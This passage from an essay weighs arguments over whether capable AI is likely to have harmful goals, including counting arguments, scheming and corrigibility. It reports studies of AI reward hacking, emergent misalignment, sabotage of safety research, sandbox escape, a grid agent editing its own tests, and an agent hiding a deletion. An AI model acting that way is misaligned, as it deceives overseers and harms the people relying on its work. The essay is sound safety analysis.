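The existence form supports both propositions but doesn't fully establish either. A nice superintelligence might be possible in principle but beyond any method people have, so the proposition about success needs at least part of the buildable form. The proposition about failure depends on what "not automatically" means. If it means that niceness isn't guaranteed, the thesis is enough, at least for agents that people could build. If it means that a badly made AI would keep its bad goal, we also need the Gandhi argument, that agents tend to protect the goals they have. How much effort to put into preventing failure depends on how often failures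 would stay bad. Cooper thinks that any uncertainty justifies some concern about AI safety, but that the more confident we are that AI will turn out well, the more we should prioritize other problems.

The existence form is even less informative for someone designing an AI. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes that this "logical-existence claim" shows why alignment is hard but offers "little direct guidance" about which objectives remain feasible under realistic safety constraints. Nayebi is right about the guidance but wrong that the claim shows why alignment is hard, because the possibility of bad goals doesn't show that good ones are hard to instil.

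Nayebi's guidance concerns corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down. He proves that no single reward signal can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can tamper with its reward or shut down and where some disasters still earn reward. He therefore gives the agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

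Suppose that deferring scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, with a weight of 100, while the task scores between −10 and 10 with a weight of 1. Leaving the other goals aside, an agent that acts without permission loses 200 points and can gain at most 20, so it waits for permission. (The numbers are invented, but Nayebi's proof uses gaps between the weights in the same way.)

Nayebi says that this work qualifies the orthogonality thesis, because only some utility functions remain once a designer requires corrigibility. The existence form is unaffected, since it also covers agents whose designers don't require corrigibility. Even within Nayebi's design, the task at the bottom of the list can be almost anything with a capped score, including making paperclips.

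## Adding a premise about which goals are likely

The existence form leaves open how often any goal will occur, so a conclusion about likely goals needs a probability distribution over the goals that real development produces. Let *d* stand for a way of developing a highly capable AI, including who builds it, what they want, which data they use and how they train it. Then

P(G = *g*) = Σ P(*d*) × P(G = *g* | *d*)

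where the sum runs over all the ways of development that people might follow. Adding this up over every harmful *g* gives the probability that the AI has a harmful goal.

Nobody knows these numbers, so people who draw conclusions about risk add a premise meant to stand in for them. Each such premise combines a claim about what follows if the goals have certain weights, which mathematics can settle, with a claim that they do have those weights, which only evidence about AI development can settle.

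### What designers want and what AIs inherit

Two of Bostrom's ways to predict an AI's final goal could supply such a premise. The AI may pursue the goal its designers chose, if they can make it do so stably, or it may inherit a person's motives, if it began as a copy of a human brain. Most people, including most developers, don't want to harm others, so both premises point towards benign goals.

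Both are also conditional. Bostrom makes the first conditional on the designers' success, and for the second he warns that copying, running or enhancing a brain could corrupt its values. Suppose that every developer aims for a benign goal and 90% succeed. If the failures mostly produce goals close to the intended ones, so that only one failure in 20 is harmful, 0.5% of AIs have harmful goals. If nearly all the failures are harmful, nearly 10% do. So even someone who trusts the developers' intentions needs a further premise about which goals the failures produce.

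In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen applies the inheritance premise to language models. He argues that a model trained to predict human writing absorbs human values along with human knowledge, because authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will look for better machines and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it will propose using human bodies at zero.

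Zero is too low, even by his own account. He says that a model trying to save a user from dismissal might dig up material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. Human writing also includes many blackmailers, at least in fiction. A model that predicts human writing can imitate many kinds of people, and its goals will depend on which of them later training brings out.

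How often engineers succeed and how much a model inherits from its data are empirical questions. A theorem could show that a method preserves a goal under stated conditions, as Everitt and colleagues did for agents that can rewrite themselves, but it could not show that developers will meet those conditions.

### Counting goals

According to the counting premise, benign goals are a tiny share of all possible goals. If an AI that misses its intended goal gets one at random instead, that goal will almost certainly be harmful.

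*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more careful version of the argument. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. So most of the possible AIs that get high reward are schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of this argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something explains why training would avoid it.

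Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A network that has learned to add must get every problem right, while one that has only memorized the 992 can give any answer to the rest, so there are vastly more ways to memorize than to add. A function picked at random from those that fit the training problems would get ten given new problems right with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

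Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks that memorize do exist. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples, which produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. These networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training finds the good ones even though memorizing ones are nearby, so it isn't picking at random.

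Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities:

| How we divide the goals | Classes | Benign classes | Probability of a benign goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or harmful | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One benign goal and 999 harmful ones | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
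| 999 variants of the benign goal, and one class for everything harmful | 1,000 | 999 | 999/1,000 |

The AI is the same in every row. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equal-sided triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and we draw a random line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how the choice is made, which for goals means saying how training works.

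A mathematical proof can have the same weakness. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that an agent's best policy avoids shutdown under most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leaves many. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most of the shuffled rewards favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see little difference between counting sheep forever and shutting down. If so, we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do.

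Defenders of counting arguments can reply that friendly goals have a tiny share under almost any method of choosing goals, unless we put very specific information into the method. A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* made this argument, which is better than insisting on one way of dividing up the possible goals. The essay's writer called it "a counting argument about counting arguments" and compared it to a case in biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not hard for a selection process to produce legs.

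The two are closer than they sound. Friendly goals need specific information, but training data provide an enormous amount of it. The reader illustrated this with admittedly made-up odds. A random superintelligent network might be friendly one time in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but training on human text and then on feedback might raise the chance to about 50%. On those figures, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on training, and counting gives only the starting odds.

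The parody about addition has a weak point too. A developer can catch a network that has memorized its answers by giving it new sums, but a system capable of scheming would give the right answers whatever its goal was, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The reader who raised this objection in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay also doubted that it applies to today's best language models. But if an AI ever becomes capable of scheming, its success in ordinary training will no longer be evidence that it has the intended goal.

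Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make it that unlikely, so a figure this low needs separate evidence. They sketch some, such as the claim that scheming would take chains of if-then reasoning that are hard to implement in a neural network. That claim is less persuasive now that models routinely reason through long chains of written steps.

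### Weighting goals by simplicity

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that a sound counting argument counts the programs that produce a behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. Suppose every program is 20 bits long and the machine ignores any bits after the part it needs. If the rule for addition needs 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs implement it, which is 2⁻⁵ of all programs. If a certain memorized table needs 12 bits, only 2⁸ = 256 programs implement it, which is 2⁻¹² of all programs. Counting programs therefore amounts to weighting each behaviour by 2 to the minus the number of bits it needs, and the argument no longer predicts that networks will memorize.

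The same weights can go on goals. Say that one benign goal takes 10 bits to describe and that all the others are harmful.

| Goals | Number | Bits each | Total weight, in units of 2⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Simple and harmful | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Complicated and harmful | 1,000 | 25 | 0.12 |

If all goals count equally, one in 1,004 is benign. If they are weighted by simplicity, the benign goal has 4 / 7.12 of the total, or about 56%. If it took 15 bits instead of 10, its share would drop to about 4%. The thousand complicated goals hardly matter in either case. The result depends almost entirely on whether the benign goal takes fewer bits than a few rivals. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting still adds once goals are weighted by simplicity.

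Another reader replied that a description can be short because it leaves the goal out, as in "pursue whatever is stored in this part of memory". If that description takes 6 bits, its weight is 64 in the table's units. Nearly all random memory contents would be harmful goals, so the benign share falls from 56% to about 6%. This is the best case for combining the two premises, because many complicated goals share one short description.

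This reasoning requires an AI whose goal is a separate component, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces one. They regard a goal as a compact description of how a system behaves, which we can predict from the behaviour in its training data. Even if a system contains an explicit objective, it may not pursue that objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, with enough proposals, the winner would be something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The planner wouldn't blackmail anyone to avoid lawsuits, which is some reassurance about scheming, but patients still wouldn't get their operations.

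In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counts the ways to get different kinds of AI that would all do well in training. He says there is essentially only one way for an AI to have exactly the trainers' goals built in, but many ways for it to get its goals by referring to a record of what the trainers want. He argues that the default outcome is a deceptive AI. The strength of this argument depends on how long a description each kind of AI needs inside a real network, which nobody has measured.

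Bostrom's claim that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build uses simplicity in a different sense, since it is about effort. The claim was plausible when a programmer had to write the goal in code, because a few lines can define the decimals of pi but nobody can write code that defines human welfare. But developers now train AI instead of writing its goals, and a goal that is short in a programming language may not be simple for a trained network. For a network that has learned from human conversation, "be helpful" may be easier to pick out than Bostrom's example of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

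In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a part of his report, Carlsmith complains about this kind of vagueness. He says discussions are often unclear about which notion of simplicity they mean and how training is supposed to select for it. Belrose and Pope argue that if a simple goal is one with a short description in an efficient language, meaning a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then "simple goals are likely" is true by definition and uninformative. On any other definition, we have to find out what training favours. In another parody of the argument, they point out that a network that gives the same answer to every unfamiliar problem seems simpler than one that can add, but training doesn't favour it.

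A capable agent might also simplify its own goal. Bostrom notes that storing or processing part of a utility function takes resources, so an agent has a reason to drop a part that is unlikely ever to matter. For example, suppose a clause has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting a choice with 1,000 units of utility at stake. Keeping the clause is worth 0.001 units, so if storing it uses resources worth 0.01 units, the agent is better off without it. But this is a reason to drop only parts that barely matter by the agent's own standard, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to reduce a complicated concern for people to a wish for paperclips.

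Shorter programs provably make up a larger share of all programs. But the claim that gradient descent, the usual training method, picks programs in roughly those proportions is empirical, as is any claim about how long a description of "benign" would be in the network's own terms.

### Competition between AIs

Another premise that makes some goals more likely than others is that competition will leave the goals that help the AIs that have them win, whatever goals AIs start with. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open have an advantage over those that value something like paperclips. It predicts that the long-run winners will want more intelligence for its own sake. Its example is human history, in which an ancient urge to explore the next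 valley has turned into a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe, so goals seem to broaden as minds become more capable.

Suppose that paperclip agents and intelligence-seeking agents start with equal resources, and that having a narrow goal reduces the paperclip agents' growth factor by 1% in each round. After *n* rounds, the paperclip agents have 0.99ⁿ times as much as the intelligence-seeking agents. Their share of the total is about 47% after 10 rounds, 27% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. Any steady disadvantage, however small, eventually reduces their share to almost nothing.

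The conclusion depends on the number of rounds. If one AI gets far enough ahead by round 10 to stop the competition, it is almost as likely to be a paperclip agent as not. The essay calls this the crux and replies that a lone winner would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. That is true, but it gives the winner only an instrumental reason to stay intelligent, and without rivals nothing would eliminate an AI for wanting paperclips.

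A reader also questioned whether competition favours intelligence. Ants thrive because they fit their surroundings well, and programs can easily copy themselves and steal useful mechanisms from one another. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might therefore beat a few very smart ones. The writer answered that ants don't compete with us for control of the future, and that if they did, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That argument holds for ants and humans, but it doesn't show which of two kinds of software would win.

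Even if the essay is right, its premise gives no reason to expect benign AI. An AI that wants intelligence above everything has no more reason to spare us than one that wants paperclips, and the writer does not claim that peaceful coexistence is likely. The premise would narrow the possible goals to one kind, which may not be safe.

Heylighen holds that AI systems lack the drive to stay alive that organisms evolved, because people keep the systems that are useful to them. Selection by users does favour helpful AI. But he also describes how teachers judged by exam results end up teaching to the test. Selecting AIs for what pleases users could go wrong in the same way, by favouring those that only look helpful.

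His deeper argument is that intelligence can't work without values to determine what matters. He estimates that a chess game allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, and that there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer can rank them all by how many paperclips they lead to. Living things cope because evolution has given them many partial guides, such as pain and the taste of bitter food. Language models cope because they learn what is relevant from human writing, and they learn values in the process.

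This is a good reason to think that an agent needs more than a goal and the ability to calculate, but it doesn't show that the guides have to be human values. A chess program also considers only a small fraction of the possible moves, guided by a learned sense of which positions tend to win. A paperclip agent could learn in the same way which situations tend to lead to paperclips. Heylighen may well be right that today's language models acquire knowledge and values together. But they do so because of their training data, and training on other signals could change that.

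### Objectives that people specify badly

Another premise is that almost any objective people write down or teach will be harmful when a very capable AI pursues it. Unlike the counting premise, it grants that the developers are aiming at something good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns it into a theorem.

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent chooses a policy, and the environment then produces an outcome. The designer's true preferences give each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent doesn't have them. It has a proxy, such as a reward model that developers have fitted to people's choices, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It knows exactly how the environment works. Three more features are important:

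- The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the environment allows.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent of one another.

They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that are ignorant of what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment. A humanoid robot of this kind would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable and pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, so it rearranges the world into something worth almost nothing to us. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

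To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least a certain amount of information about the true preferences:

information ≥ (1 / *p*) × D

D = *s* log₂(*s* / *q*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*) / (1 − *q*))

Here *s* is the safety threshold, and *q* is roughly the value that the capable agent with the unrelated objective achieves. The attainability, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1 / *p* appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each safe outcome has one chance in 1,000 of being attainable, the designer has to describe about 1,000 of them before one is likely to be attainable.

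Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, which makes D about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is about the length of a novel and is no obstacle. If *p* is one in 10¹⁵, the proxy needs at least 500 terabytes. The theorem is the same in both cases, so the alarming conclusion depends on the actual values of these quantities. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required is prohibitively large. For a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them.

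One example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. A proxy objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a software change accepted, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. The designers could forbid this trick, but they can't list every possible trick in advance.

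The weakest assumption is that values are independent. Under it, an agent told that one blackout is bad learns nothing about a slightly different blackout, whereas people and trained networks routinely generalize. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The bound keeps its form, but *p* is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

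That holds for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the grid runs roughly as it does now" would nearly always be within reach. With *p* at 0.9, the requirement in the example falls to under 5 bits. The theorem would then no longer be a reason to expect catastrophe, though a safe objective might still be hard to specify, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

They also prove a more hopeful result. If some ignorant policies do better than others, then for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy carrying that much information and a limited degree of optimization that together do better than the ignorant but harmless agent. Developers already limit optimization in practice, for example by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early. The theorem would also not apply to an agent that kept learning what people want, because its proxy would no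 longer be fixed in advance.

The results cover any objective that current methods produce, but they assume an agent that maximizes that objective. Developers typically stop training a model before they deploy it, and Marklund and colleagues point out that the deployed model isn't explicitly optimizing anything. Whether it behaves as if it were is an empirical question that they leave to future work.

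### How bad the goals would have to be

Thorstad points out that a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. He argues that a case for human extinction or permanent disempowerment needs a premise about severity, and that its defenders usually skip it by moving between claims of increasing strength:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
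2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The first doesn't imply the second, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The second doesn't imply the third either, since most people pursue some money and power but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

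He describes two ways in which an AI's values could be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives human disempowerment much less negative value than it should. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Suppose an AI values each extra cup of tea at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −10¹². It would leave us alone if taking over yielded a billion extra cups, but 10¹³ cups would outweigh the harm. Two AIs with the same values could therefore behave very differently depending on how much they could gain, and an AI that is harmless while it is weak might not stay harmless.

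Thorstad doubts that training would produce values this bad. He thinks the famous examples of misspecified goals come from very simple systems, or from imagining that someone would type "cure cancer as quickly as possible" into a machine that takes it literally. He gave that goal to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also thinks that systems trained on a broad range of situations will misgeneralize less, much as humans do.

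The conversation shows that the model knows what people would object to. Dung's amoral professor of ethics and a schemer would both have given the same answer. To learn what the model would do, we would have to watch it act when it had something to gain. Thorstad's challenge is still fair, because the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the values will be that bad.

Marklund and colleagues come closest to meeting the demand. Their theorem concerns outcomes that are catastrophic by definition, so it doesn't treat "misaligned" as if it meant "disastrous". But it assumes an agent that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit, and values that don't generalize from one outcome to the next. Most of Thorstad's reasons for optimism are reasons to doubt that language models fit these assumptions.

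## Testing that premise on trained models

Developers have trained language models of very different ability, so researchers can check some premises about likely goals against real systems. The independence form is the easiest to check. If it holds for these models, a model's capability gives no information about its values.

### What a test would look like

The simplest test is to score many models for ability and for some value, such as honesty, and see whether the two scores correlate. If they do, the cause may still be something else. Suppose two developers make 20 models each. The careful developer's models cheat on 5% of tasks and the careless developer's on 30%, whatever their ability. If most of the careful developer's models are strong and most of the careless developer's are weak, stronger models will cheat less on average, even though ability has no effect on cheating.

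| | Strong models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 15 models, 5% cheating | 5 models, 5% cheating |
| Careless developer | 5 models, 30% cheating | 15 models, 30% cheating |
| Average | 11.25% | 23.75% |

The strong models cheat about half as often as the weak ones. The independence form is false for these 40 models, because learning that a model is strong should lower our estimate of how much it cheats. But ability has no effect on cheating here. If the careless developer also made 15 strong models and 5 weak ones, strong and weak models would both cheat on 17.5% of tasks. Arguments about risk concern AIs that don't exist yet, so it matters whether a pattern comes from ability or from who trains the strongest models.

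To separate the two, an experimenter could train models of several sizes on the same data in the same way, so that only ability varies, and then keep the size fixed, change the data or the rewards, and check whether ability changes along with the values. This would be extremely expensive for the most capable models, and each existing study does only part of it.

The number of models is also small. With 20 unrelated models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Real models are related, since a few developers make most of them and train them on much the same text. So finding no clear trend doesn't show that ability and values are independent.

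### Whether preferences become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 language models, 18 of them open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two events it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

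Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a utility function.

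Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in under 1%. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

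More capable models also had more similar utilities, and some particular values changed with ability:

- Larger models mostly had a stronger dislike of outcomes in which an AI gains power through force, although a few capable models were exceptions.
- Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed.
- Models moderately favoured gaining power without force, and ability made no difference to this.

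So among these models, the independence form is false for at least two values. One of the trends is reassuring, but the other isn't, because a model that doesn't want its values changed could be harder to correct. However, the study didn't find that models resist such changes.

This finding doesn't establish Convergence, because the study can't separate the effects of ability and training data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, because developers use overlapping text. Larger models learn more from that text, including more of its values. If so, the finding supports Heylighen's premise that models inherit human values, but it is little evidence of what an equally capable AI would value if it learned from something else.

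Larger models may also look more alike partly because they answer more consistently, which makes their measured utilities less noisy. Suppose that two small models have exactly the same preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is random. Their measured utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5. Two large models with the same preferences and 10% noise will have a correlation of about 0.9, even though the underlying agreement is no greater.

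### How stable these preferences are

In the study's most widely quoted result, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny this preference when asked directly, and they regard it as a hidden value. But a model that values all lives equally can't indicate that when it has to answer "A" or "B", and the method can turn a slight leaning into a large ratio.

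They modelled the utility of saving *N* lives in a given country as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. As an invented example, let *a* be 0.1, Δ*b* be 0.23, and the variance of each outcome again be 0.5. The exchange rate is then about ten to one, but the model would pick the favoured country only 59% of the time when choosing between one life in each. A ratio like this depends as much on how weakly the model responds to the number of lives as on how strongly it favours one country.

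Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the cultural preferences of leading models and found that their answers varied greatly with the format of the question. A model's leanings on some cultural dimensions also didn't predict its leanings on others. The variation with format is compatible with the low rate of circular preferences, because a model can be consistent within one format and change its answers in another. So a utility function fitted to one kind of question may not describe what the model would do when writing code or managing someone's email.

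### Narrow training with broad effects

Another way to study the premise is to keep a model's size fixed and change its values. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained no statements about ethics or AI. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

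In another version of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code, but the broad change didn't appear. This suggests that the change depended on what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and not on the code alone. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so testing it without the phrase would have missed the problem.

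Researchers at OpenAI studied models that had changed in this way and found internal features that they associated with a "toxic persona" and that controlled much of the behaviour. Training a model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse the change.

For the orthogonality thesis, the important question is whether the models became less capable. The original experiment leaves this unclear, because many of the answers, especially from smaller models, were confused. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for the earlier open models. Misalignment appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.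 This is evidence that ability didn't collapse, but not that it stayed the same, because coherence here means only that an answer makes sense. A model could give coherent answers and still have become worse at solving hard mathematics problems or carrying out a week-long project.

Later work used conditions closer to ordinary training. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks used in training also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although they still cheated. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat again went on to more serious misbehaviour.

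### How freely developers can adjust goals

These experiments count against the idea that a given level of ability comes with a given set of values. The same model, at nearly the same ability, can be helpful or malicious depending on a few thousand training examples. But the experiments also count against picturing a goal as a part that developers can swap without affecting the rest, because training that changed one habit also caused many unintended changes.

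The connection between values can also help developers. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census profiles. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell on questions outside the training. The share of open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option dropped from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the model may have become a little less consistent.

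The coherent misaligned models are some evidence against a strong version of Railton's hypothesis that moral learning and general learning are entangled, which might seem to predict that a model that turns malicious will also become less intelligent. But Railton's claim is about how a mind learns, and these models had already learned from human writing before they were retrained. Training on a few hundred good examples can reverse the change, which suggests that the models still understood good behaviour. A fairer test would be to train a model from the beginning on text with the ethical content removed and then compare its ability with that of a normal model.

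### Comparisons of capable models in 2026

Most recent comparisons measure reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good score or make the work look finished. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

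| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are all advanced models, yet the rate for the worst is nearly 80 times the rate for the best. Differences in ability probably don't explain most of a spread this large. The developer matters but doesn't explain all of it, because Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The tracker doesn't hold data or training methods fixed, so it can't show which choices caused the differences.

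The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether more capable models cheat more often. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses hacking exercises in which models search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters. AISI counted as cheating any attempt to go outside the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, but across developers, more capable models didn't do so more often. AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, not only on ability.

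The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and warns that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. If it mostly missed clever cheating, a more capable model would seem to cheat less than it does.

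AISI also has a more serious test, in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI laboratory and could sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In a later round, AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. But when the test started with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These are all Anthropic models, and the rates don't rise or fall steadily from one version to the next.

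The clearest improvement is in later models by the same company. In tests with a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosed environment an agent is supposed to stay inside), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

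Ability rose while the misbehaviour fell by a factor of about 13, which is a counterexample to any claim that more capable models must behave worse. It doesn't show that ability caused the improvement, because Anthropic had strong reasons to train against this behaviour after Mythos 5.

### From behaviour in tests to final goals

A model's cheating rate can change a great deal with the test conditions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

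Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing other agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), about 20,000 agents running on six leading models worked on shared tasks. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. When those agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

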